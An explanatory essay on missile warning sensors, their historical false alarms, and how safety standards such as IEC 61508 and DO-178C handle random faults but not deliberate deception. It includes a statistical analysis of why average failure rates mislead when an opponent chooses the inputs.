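# Safety standards, random faults and the deliberate deception of missile warning sensors

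## What does missile warning do, and how could it be deceived?

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch or attack with satellites and radars and reporting it to commanders. The United States and the Soviet Union both built warning networks during the Cold War, and their successors still run day and night. Like airliners and chemical plants, these networks depend on electronics and software that must work when needed. Engineers have written standards for such equipment, including DO-178C for aircraft software and IEC 61508 for the electronics that keep industrial machinery safe. Both standards address broken parts and design mistakes.

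An opponent could also deceive a warning sensor by manipulating what it measures. Even with every part working as designed, the sensor could then report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one. Judging whether any standard covers this hazard requires knowing how a measurement becomes a warning and where in that process an opponent could interfere.

### From launch to warning

A ballistic missile is easiest to detect while its engines burn. Infrared sensors in orbit pick up the heat of the exhaust and alert the ground within seconds, according to The Conversation's *A web of sensors* (2026), written by a former US Air Force officer. The main American satellites for this work form the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Six of them are in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, according to Reuters' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*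 (2024). In September 2026, the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program, which dated from 1970, as Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. The Space Force is preparing to field a successor network.

Once the engines cut out, the bright signal disappears and radars take over. A radar sends out radio waves, and its operators use the echoes to work out where the missile is and where it is heading. The AN/FPS-132, a large American warning radar, has a range of more than 3,000 miles (4,828 km).

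An intercontinental missile takes about twenty to thirty minutes to reach its target, according to *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* in The National Interest. If it covers 10,000 km in thirty minutes, or about 330 km a minute, a radar near the target with a range of 4,828 km has it in range for roughly the last fifteen minutes. The United States gains some minutes by placing radars forward, in Greenland and Britain. Even so, the infrared report is the only one available for a good part of the flight.

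Most of what is public about the work inside the warning centres comes from a 111-page instruction on missile warning. US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, issued it in 2011 and released a partly blacked-out copy in 2018. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that newer procedures may have replaced it. Strategic Command distinguishes detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a real event from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out, from features such as location and direction, whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means passing the result to command centres. For an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command,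 validates the report and warns both governments.

A warning centre decides whether something is real and whom it threatens, and the president decides how to respond. An article in War on the Rocks describes, and argues against, an option called launch under attack. Under this option, sensor data that indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence" are enough for officials to alert the White House and convene the president and advisers. The president may then order a launch even if nobody has conclusively confirmed that the warning is genuine. The time allowed for each step is not public. Strategic Command redacted the ten measures it uses to grade regional warning, which Hayes thinks include the time from sensor to report.

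The main safeguard against acting on a false warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming the warning with two types of sensor that rely on different physics, typically infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight reflected off cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo on a missile's path. Similarly, an orbiting satellite returns a radar echo but has no burning engine for infrared sensors to detect at a launch site. In the best-known false alarm of this kind, in 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes this as an accident of automation.

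Strategic Command also wants "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites watch the same area from different angles. This improves the estimate of where the missile is, but both satellites still rely on infrared, so anything that imitates a missile's plume well enough to deceive one has a fair chance of deceiving the other.

### False alarms, missed detections and the threshold

A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening, and a missed detection is a failure to report a real attack. Strategic Command's nearly equivalent terms are "false report", a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the release criteria, and "mission failure", a qualifying event for which no operator released a report.

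Suppose a detector gives each event a score, higher for events that look more like a launch, and reports every event that scores above a threshold *t*. The false alarm probability is the chance that a harmless event scores above *t*, and the missed detection probability is the chance that a real launch scores at or below it. Raising *t* lowers the false alarm probability but raises the missed detection probability. Only a better sensor or a better way of scoring can reduce both at once. Strategic Command acknowledges this trade-off in its instruction, which describes the relation between carrying out a warning role and the rate of anomalous reports as adjustable, and adds that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

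Combining two sensors can reduce false alarms or missed launches, depending on how their reports are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000 and misses one launch in 100, and that their errors are independent. If commanders believe a warning only when both sensors report it, false alarms fall to one in a million, but misses rise to almost two in 100. If they believe either sensor alone, misses fall to one in 10,000, but false alarms rise to about two in 1,000. American practice falls between these two rules, because a report from one type of sensor still counts toward the threat assessment. These reductions depend on the errors being independent, so an opponent who can supply a matching false picture to both sensors removes the benefit.

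The threshold is a policy choice, and the United States sets it differently for attacks on the homeland and for regional wars. Warning of an attack on the homeland must be "unambiguous". Hayes, who finds that word throughout the instruction, calls it misleading because real information usually arrives degraded. Warning in a regional war follows a doctrine called "assured" warning. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that commanders prefer a fast report to a certain one, and they accept more false reports as a result. An operator must take two separate actions to release a regional warning message in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis.

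According to Hayes, an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado brings six to twenty missiles, compared with hundreds in a day during the recent wars in Ukraine and with Iran. This volume adds to the strain and is one reason for the interest in automated readers.

### Machine learning in missile warning

A learned detector is a detection program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by an engineer, as in older programs. The United States probably uses one in some part of its missile warning processing, though the evidence comes from a company with a product to sell.

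The company is SciTec, and the product is part of the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the ground system for the infrared satellites. Space Operations Command, which runs the satellites for the Space Force, announced that a warning squadron at Buckley had accepted the second FORGE delivery for operational use on 23 September 2025. In its press release, SciTec (2025) advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said the new processing was more sensitive and found stealthier threats sooner. Space Systems Command, which bought the software, announced the same milestone without mentioning AI. Neither body has published which steps a trained model performs. A model that cleans up an image before a conventional program examines it raises fewer questions than one that decides whether there has been a launch.

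Other evidence of current use is general. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a March 2026 framework in which the Space Force lists systems that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats among its examples of mission-specific AI. The Space Force does not give the number of these systems or their place in the warning chain. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the data and assess the threat.

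Projects still in development or planning go further. In 2024, Agahi reports, Northrop Grumman was building machine learning software for the Space Force to cut the number of false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. SciTec emphasised sensitivity and Northrop emphasised fewer false tracks, and setting a detection threshold means trading one against the other. Neither company's claim comes with public error rates. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine satellite imagery, radar feeds and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) gives the target delay as no more than five seconds, and preferably two. The office wants the alerts to support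 analysts or to drive "automated workflows", which leaves open how much a person would check. This is a request for proposals, and nothing in it is in service. Earlier-stage work includes a research programme that the Space Force opened at Stanford in May 2026, which pairs service members with academics on AI for space operations, according to *Space Force to Advance Data-Driven Space Operations With Stanford-Based AI Accelerator* (Jamison, 2026).

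Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told a 2026 symposium that the Pentagon is integrating AI as it modernises its nuclear forces and their communications (Defense Daily, *STRATCOM*). In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) think that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, treats AI as starting to creep into command and early warning. These views are compatible if AI is entering nuclear command slowly and its first uses are modest.

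Scharre and Depp also note that in November 2024 China joined the United States in publicly stating that people, not AI, must keep control of nuclear weapons. That commitment covers the decision to use a weapon. Both states remain free to use a learned detector earlier in the process, where it would shape the information people use to make that decision.

Less public information is available about other states. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a system intended to allow a counterattack after the loss of the national leadership. It automates part of a response, but that isn't evidence that Russia now uses learned detectors to process data from its satellites or radars. Comparable accounts of machine learning in Chinese, Indian or Pakistani missile warning are hard to find.

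### Five routes to a false picture

There are five broad ways an opponent could mislead the people who assess missile warnings. They differ in where the false information enters, and that determines which engineers and standards might be expected to stop it.

In a network intrusion, an intruder breaks into the computers or links that carry warning data and inserts a missile track that no satellite or radar measured. Futter, writing on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, quotes the Global Zero Commission on Nuclear Risk Reduction, which asked whether unauthorised actors could "spoof early warning networks into reporting attack indications".

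Engineers use "spoofing" in a narrower sense, to mean sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. For example, a transmitter might send a radar an imitation echo, so that an object appears on the screen where the sky is empty. In a speech reported by Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* in 2026, Correll described the radio spectrum that American radar uses as a contested space.

A misleading real object leads to a wrong conclusion even though the sensor measures it accurately. A decoy is a real object built to be mistaken for a target, such as a light balloon that reflects radar much as a warhead does. A rocket with no warhead, flown on a path that resembles an attack, could mislead in the same way. Existing software has trouble separating objects that fly close together, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's request.

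The remaining two routes exist only where a learned detector reads the data. One is an adversarial input, which is an input chosen to make the detector err. The usual laboratory example is a picture with small, deliberate changes that a person would overlook but that lead an image program to name the wrong object. For a warning satellite, the equivalent would be a heat pattern that makes the detector score a launch as sunlight on cloud, or sunlight on cloud as a launch. It is much harder to establish whether anyone could produce such a pattern in the real world, at that distance and without access to the detector, than whether it works on a stored image.

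The other is corrupted training data. Someone slips mislabelled recordings into the archive the detector learns from, and it then treats one kind of launch as harmless. Agahi describes a proposal to check a suspected launch against the infrared signatures of known missiles. An opponent may be able to influence such records without breaking into the archive, because much of what any country knows about foreign missiles comes from watching foreign tests, and the state that runs a test chooses what others can watch.

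### Who would gain?

A deceiver wants one of two things, to hide an attack or to fake one.

Hiding an attack would help a state that plans to strike first and wants to leave the victim less time to respond. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that such a state could deceive the operators as well as the equipment. Watch officers believe that a surprise nuclear strike is unlikely and tend to look for harmless explanations, so an adversary might supply one, for example for a large explosion at high altitude. Dual phenomenology protects less against hidden attacks than against false alarms, because if commanders waited for both sensor types to agree, an attacker would need to defeat only one.

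A cruder method is to destroy the sensor. According to The Conversation, Iranian forces struck an AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar and a smaller radar in Jordan in 2026, which degraded American tracking in the region. But destroying a radar alerts its owner, which deception may not do. Hiding an attack is also less useful when the victim's forces can survive the first strike. The United States has invested in forces and command systems that would work after an attack, partly to make a surprise strike less attractive.

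It is harder to see why a state would fake an attack than why it would hide one. A nuclear-armed state that convinced its rival that missiles were coming would invite retaliation. The motive is clearer in a regional war with conventional weapons, where a fake salvo could draw off interceptors, which Military Times describes as perpetually scarce, or send crews to shelter at a moment useful to the attacker. Repeated false alarms could also wear down operators' trust until they discount a real warning, which would help hide an actual attack. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a study of how network structure affects escalation, ranks attacks that exploit trust in data as the most dangerous for escalation, though it does not limit this to any one kind of sensor.

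Theorists worry most about a "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a state or non-state group provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other while it stays out of the exchange. During the Cold War, the fear was that a small or new nuclear power would set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that the idea deserves a second look. Attackers in cyberspace are hard to identify, so a third party might convince each of two rivals that the other was responsible for a cyberattack. Leaders in a crisis also expect the worst and have little time. As a small real example, the article cites a 2016 incident in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and the Pakistani defence minister answered with a veiled threat before anyone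 debunked the story.

There are good reasons for doubt. The article acknowledges that no catalytic war has ever occurred and that less sophisticated groups probably could not attack warning satellites and radars, though it expects AI to make such attacks easier. Its fictional scenarios rely mostly on faked videos, social media and false reports of missile launchers on the move. Only one mentions spoofing, and it does not specify a sensor. To fake a missile attack on the United States through the sensors, a third party would have to imitate a plausible salvo in infrared and on radar, at matching places and times, and hope that neither government called the other. The two governments might also identify the third party in time, which would make it an enemy of two nuclear-armed states.

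The argument is stronger where safeguards are weaker. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile fired between them leaves far less time to check a second sensor or make a telephone call than one fired between continents. The American regional warning system is designed to accept more false reports than the strategic system that warns the president, and Hayes points out that the two share satellites and ground stations. He fears that a regional error could reach the strategic system in minutes. A deceiver would not need to fool the whole strategic system if a false regional alarm during a war could start the escalation.

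## How do DO-178C and IEC 61508 account for failure?

Neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508 binds a missile warning centre, but an armed force could require either one by contract, as some military aircraft programmes have done with DO-178C. Both are useful models because they show in detail how engineers argue that equipment will work when needed.

### Random and systematic failure in IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission published the current edition of IEC 61508 in 2010. The standard covers safety functions, such as using a sensor, a controller and a valve to shut off a gas line when the pressure rises too high.

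A random hardware failure is a breakdown at an unpredictable time, for example when a solder joint cracks. Engineers can still estimate how often such failures happen from records of thousands of similar parts. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or procedure that causes failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. If a programmer enters a pressure limit in the wrong unit, every copy of the controller will fail at the same pressure, so replacing the controller does not help.

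Part 7 of IEC 61508 lists techniques for handling random failures and systematic faults in separate annexes. India's national edition of that part, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), lists memory tests, comparators and majority voters for controlling random hardware failures. For avoiding systematic failures, it lists structured specifications, inspections, diverse hardware and mathematical methods of checking a design. Engineers calculate a probability only for random failures. For systematic faults, they apply more demanding techniques as the required safety integrity level (SIL) rises. The 2010 edition also requires them to consider foreseeable malicious acts, but they use separate security standards for the detailed analysis.

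The safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508 runs from 1 to 4 and expresses how reliable a safety function must be. Engineers use one measure for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
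| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The average probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function is already dead when someone needs it. Consider a function with a single channel, meaning one complete path from sensor to output. Let λ be its rate of dangerous undetected failures, which disable it without anyone noticing, and let *T* be the time between the tests that would reveal them. The chance that the channel has failed *t* hours after a test is close to λ*t*, as long as that number is small. It climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, so its average is half the final value:

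average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

If λ is 2 per million hours and technicians test the channel once a year (every 8,760 hours), λ*T* is 0.0175 and the average is about 0.009. The channel would be dead for roughly one demand in 114. This is near the worse end of the SIL 2 band. Monthly tests would cut the average to about 0.0007.

Adding a second channel helps much more, if either channel can do the job alone and the two fail independently. The chance that both have failed is highest just before the yearly test, when it is 0.0175 × 0.0175, or about 0.0003. The average over the year is a third of that, (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is less than an eightieth of the average for one channel.

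Real channels are rarely independent. They may share a power supply, or one technician may miscalibrate them all. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly independent channels. Engineers represent it with a beta factor, the fraction of dangerous failures that affect all the channels at once. They estimate beta with a scored checklist that includes how far apart the channels are and how much their designs differ.

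If beta is 5%, the shared failures contribute 0.05 × λ*T* / 2, or about 0.00044. Independent failures add about 0.00009, for a total of roughly 0.0005. The pair is therefore about five times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent, and shared failures account for more than four-fifths of the risk. A third identical channel would barely help, because the 0.00044 would remain. In missile warning, dual phenomenology helps keep beta low.

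IEC 61508 classes a failure that needlessly triggers a safety function as "safe", because a plant that shuts down for no reason loses money but hurts nobody. A missile warning centre has no such harmless state. A false alarm could be even more dangerous than a missed detection, so a warning agency that adopted the standard would need a limit for each.

As with two warning sensors, requiring both channels to agree reduces needless trips but increases misses, raising the average probability of failure on demand from 0.009 to about 0.017. Many plants compromise by using three channels and a majority vote, which gives a probability of about 0.0003 before accounting for common-cause failures.

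### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Software does not wear out. If a program gives a wrong answer to some input, it would have done so on the day it was delivered and will do so whenever that input recurs. Every software fault is therefore systematic, and a "failure rate" for a program would measure how often it receives inputs that expose a fault.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, gives manufacturers a numerical target for the aircraft as a whole. It describes one accepted way to meet the FAA's safety rule for airliner systems. A catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. It must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

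Redundant hardware can reach this target. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail during the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights. But the FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent, so a second unit that might fail from the same cause as the first does not count as a backup. Two units running identical software share every fault in it. IEC 61508 instead includes common-cause failures in the calculation as a percentage.

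Testing cannot practically show that a program fails only once in a billion hours, because that would take at least a billion hours of running without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Trying every input is also impractical. A function that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need almost 600 years.

For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C describes that process for software. RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published it in 2011. It lists objectives, such as tracing every piece of code to a requirement. How many of them developers must meet depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL), which ranges from A to E and is based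 on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to.

| DAL | Worst failure condition | Highest probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | about 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | about 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | about 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
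| E | No safety effect | none | 0 | 0 |

Higher levels also demand more thorough tests. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program reports a launch if a signal is bright and either lasts ten seconds or appears to two satellites. The three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each one can change the outcome by itself.

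Safety analysts calculate failure probabilities for hardware, but no calculation shows that software meeting DO-178C's 71 objectives for level A will fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Analysts accept level A software as good enough to use with that hardware, a judgement based on experience with the process rather than a measured error rate.

The process also depends on the requirements being right, and checking them falls under a separate guideline for aircraft and systems, ARP 4754. Software that meets its requirements can still turn a false measurement into a disaster, even when nobody intends harm. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading led the flight control software to push the nose down, as its designers had specified for when the nose was too high. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of this function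 as less than catastrophic and had let it rely on one sensor at a time.

### Sabotage and accident in the definitions

The FAA defines an event as "an occurrence or condition that affects airplane safety", which seems broad enough to include an attack. It defines an external event more narrowly, as "an occurrence that has its origin distinct from the airplane". This includes gusts, lightning, bird strikes and the condition of navigation and surveillance services, but "the term does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Older accounts often apply this exclusion to "event" itself because the agency's earlier draft, published in the Federal Register, placed it there.

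The exclusion matters because engineers must consider external events when they define a failure condition. Their analysis includes a navigation signal that degrades by itself but not one that somebody degrades on purpose. The circular does list aviation security standards, including DO-326, among its related documents, so sabotage is left to other specialists.

American weapons programmes have their own safety standard, the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety*, which is closer to missile warning than either civil standard. Its foreword commits the department to protecting people from "accidental death, injury, or occupational illness" and equipment from accidental destruction. The standard defines a mishap as "an event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", damage to equipment or property, or harm to the environment. The U.S.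 Air Force similarly defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event".

These military definitions are more open to argument than the FAA's because "unintentional" describes the harm rather than its cause. If an opponent faked a missile salvo to draw off interceptors and people died in a mistaken response, a safety engineer could reasonably call the deaths unintentional and the event a mishap. If the opponent wanted those deaths, the definition excludes them on its ordinary reading. Analysts would have to know the opponent's purpose to tell whether the standard applied, which is awkward for a standard meant to guide design years in advance.

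### False alarms in the historical record

The known history of missile warning consists of accidents, and most of them fit the categories of IEC 61508. False alarms were routine during the Cold War. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a US Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. Only four incidents in that period led to the next step, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. Two involved real objects: a falling rocket body that looked like a submarine-launched missile on radar, and a Soviet training launch whose direction looked threatening.

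The earliest well-known case occurred on 5 October 1960, when the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a possible missile threat. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes signals that indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. But the radar had predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, treated the alarm as false. No part had broken, but the designers had not accounted for the moon, a systematic fault that would recur whenever the moon passed through the beam.

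On 9 November 1979, displays at several American command posts showed a mass Soviet attack that existed only in a test scenario. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software simulating an attack was testing NORAD's computers when the simulated data passed into the live display. The collection rejects the usual story that someone loaded the wrong tape.

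Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported after a four-month inquiry that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. There was still a clear systematic fault, because NORAD was running tests on the equipment it used for real warnings. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the congressional auditor.

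The alarms of 1980 had both random and systematic causes. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described them to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). To check its lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A communications computer began replacing zeros with twos at random. On 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon 200, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD added a software safeguard, but it failed to prevent a repeat on 6 June.

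Investigators traced the errors to a faulty 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that it would not fail again under test. A broken chip is a random hardware failure, but using a live warning format as the test signal was a design decision, as was giving NORAD no display of what was being sent. GAO blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. Infrared satellites and radars could not have prevented the error, because the faulty computer received their reports only after these had been merged.

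NORAD spokesmen told the senators that its computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, though NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. That is about 0.0003 per hour, roughly thirty times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. The comparison is rough, because a false message does little harm until somebody acts on it. Hart and Goldwater attributed these incidents to "random failures" in hardware and software. Under IEC 61508, the software failures would be classed as systematic rather than random.

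People caught the 1980 errors within minutes because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern of attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. A deliberate deceiver would try to remove all three clues. One of the repairs added a calculated check value to each message, which catches accidental corruption but not a forger who can calculate the value too. The senators concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, but they asked whether controllers who coped well with stray data could also have handled a real attack that arrived just after it. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

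The public account of the Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983 rests mainly on the recollections of officers, above all Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty. He judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than the five missiles reported. If sunlight reflected off clouds caused the alarm, as is usually thought, the fault was systematic, because the satellite and its software would have produced the same error whenever the sun, clouds and satellite lined up in that way.

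On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar measured its flight correctly, but the rocket resembled a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The fault was procedural, and IEC 61508 also counts such faults as systematic. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

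There is no public evidence that any of these incidents was a deliberate deception, but several show how one might work. The moon's echo misled a radar much as a fake echo would, test data reached live displays in 1979 as an intruder's data might, and the Norwegian rocket was a real object that was easy to misinterpret. The incidents also show that human judgement and cross-checks have stopped accidental false alarms, where nobody was trying to make the evidence agree.

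No one can estimate the rate of deception from the historical record. A state that could fake or hide an attack would have good reason to save the method for a war, so the lack of a known case over decades is weak evidence about what an opponent could do in wartime. The unexplained details of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms are not evidence of foul play, since the false data arose inside NORAD's own equipment both times, but they do mean that a deception built to look like a fault might remain on file as a fault. False alarms are also more likely than missed launches to appear in public records, because a false alarm sends aircraft into the air and reaches the newspapers, while a foreign test launch that a warning centre fails to notice goes unreported.

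## Why does a failure rate mislead when an opponent chooses the input?

In ordinary service, the inputs that expose a program's faults come from nature and routine traffic, at a rate engineers can estimate. An opponent who knows of a fault can deliberately supply an input that exposes it.

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin gives the example of a device that cuts the power when current leaks. Suppose the device is known to malfunction about once a year, and a building's safety analysis relies on that figure. An intruder reprograms the device through a smart meter so that it malfunctions. Each time the owner resets it, the intruder does the same thing the next day. The device now malfunctions about 365 times as often as the analysis assumed, although its parts are as reliable as before.

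### Average error and worst-case error

To write the difference down for a missile warning detector, let *x* be a harmless scene, meaning everything the sensor measures at one moment when nobody has launched a missile. Let *D*(*x*) be 1 if the detector reports a launch and 0 otherwise. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that *x* occurs naturally, and let *A* be the set of harmless scenes that an opponent can produce.

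average false alarm rate = sum of *P*(*x*) × *D*(*x*) over all harmless scenes

worst-case false alarm rate = largest value of *D*(*x*) among the scenes in *A*

The average weights each mistake by how often nature produces the scene. The worst case ignores those weights, because the opponent will pick the scene that works. If a detector has a billion equally likely harmless scenes and gets one of them wrong, its average false alarm rate is one in a billion, the order of probability that the FAA accepts for a catastrophic failure. Its worst-case rate is 1 if the opponent can produce that scene and 0 if they cannot. (Noise in a real sensor blurs these figures, so the worst case becomes the highest chance of a false alarm that the opponent can arrange.)

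The worst case an opponent can cause is therefore not always higher than the failure rate on natural scenes. For example, the moon set off the Thule radar in 1960, but no opponent could control the moon. The worst case depends on *A*, the set of inputs the opponent can produce, and a record of natural scenes contains no information about that set. *A* depends on the opponent's transmitters and rockets and on what they know about the detector.

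Researchers who study learned detectors often use a measure between these two. They take natural scenes, let the opponent alter each one within some limit, and find the share in which the opponent can cause an error. For some neural networks they can prove an upper bound on that share, but the proof covers only alterations within the limit.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose engineers run a detector on 10,000 harmless scenes and get no false alarm. If the true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance is about 5% at *p* = 3 in 10,000 and smaller at higher rates, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. In general, when no trial gives a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of trials. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million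 scenes without a false alarm.

This reasoning assumes that the test scenes and the future scenes come independently from the same source. A season missing from the test is enough to break that assumption, and an opponent breaks it deliberately by choosing the scenes. Suppose one scene in 100,000 fools the detector. A test of 10,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. An opponent who has a copy of the detector and runs a million similar scenes through it can expect to find ten that fool it, and needs only one that they can reproduce in the real world.

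More refined statistics depend on the same condition. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, built a detector for falsified readings from Melbourne's pedestrian counters. They set its alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which ranks the scores from a past period and places the threshold so that at most a chosen share of new readings will exceed it by chance. The guarantee holds if past and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Seasonal changes already violate this, so the team adjusts the threshold over time. The method also assumes that nobody tampered with the sensors during the calibration period. The team concedes that nobody can verify this, and that an attacker who reached the archive would have invalidated the guarantee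 before the detector ran.

### Two sensors and one opponent

Under dual phenomenology, an infrared satellite and a radar that each give a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000 should err together only once in a million events. That figure comes from a multiplication:

*P*(infrared errs) × *P*(radar errs, given that infrared has erred)

Multiplying the satellite's and the radar's error rates, each 1 in 1,000, gives a joint false alarm rate of one in a million only if the errors are independent. Suppose that an opponent tries to deceive both sensors, succeeds against the satellite half the time and, when that works, succeeds against the radar two times in five. The chance of a joint false alarm during the attempt is then one in five, which is 200,000 times the calculated figure, even though neither sensor's natural error rate has changed. The common-cause factor in IEC 61508 does not correct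 for this, because engineers score it from how the channels are built, and the common cause here is a person deliberately deceiving both.

A second sensor still makes the opponent's work harder. According to *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), attackers who know how two measurements are related can often shape their attack to pass a cross-check, but they often have to compromise several sensors at once to do so.

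The number of sensors an opponent must defeat depends on whether the aim is to fake an attack or hide one. Suppose a centre issues a warning when at least *k* of its *n* sensors report a launch. To fake an attack, the opponent must deceive *k* sensors. To hide one, the opponent must blind *n* − *k* + 1, so that fewer than *k* remain. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of sensors, raising *k* makes faking harder and hiding easier. With two sensors the total is three, so one of the two deceptions needs only one sensor. With three sensors and a majority vote, the opponent must defeat two in either case.

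However, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), creating a false positive in sensors that detect radar, seismic waves or other emissions may be easier than perfectly suppressing a real signal. If so, there is some reason to require sensors to agree before anyone acts on a warning, even though this makes an attack easier to hide.

### Attempts times success

Deception adds a second term to the number of false alarms a centre should expect. Let *N* be the number of harmless events the centre must judge each year, and *p* the natural false alarm rate per event. Let *a* be the number of deception attempts each year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds.

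expected false alarms per year = *N* × *p* + *a* × *s*

When the expected number of false alarms in a year is small, it is close to the probability of at least one. For example, if a system sees 100,000 events a year and the natural false alarm rate is one in a million per event, the expected number of natural false alarms is 0.1 a year. If an opponent attempts a deception once every ten years with a one-in-five chance of success, that adds 0.02. The total is 0.12 a year, or one false alarm in about eight years.

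If engineers make the detector ten times better on natural scenes, the total falls to 0.03. A second tenfold improvement brings it only to 0.021, and further work on natural scenes cannot take it below 0.02. Over the two improvements, the share of false alarms that are deliberate rises from one in six to about 19 in 20, but the people on watch may still believe from long experience that false alarms come from faults.

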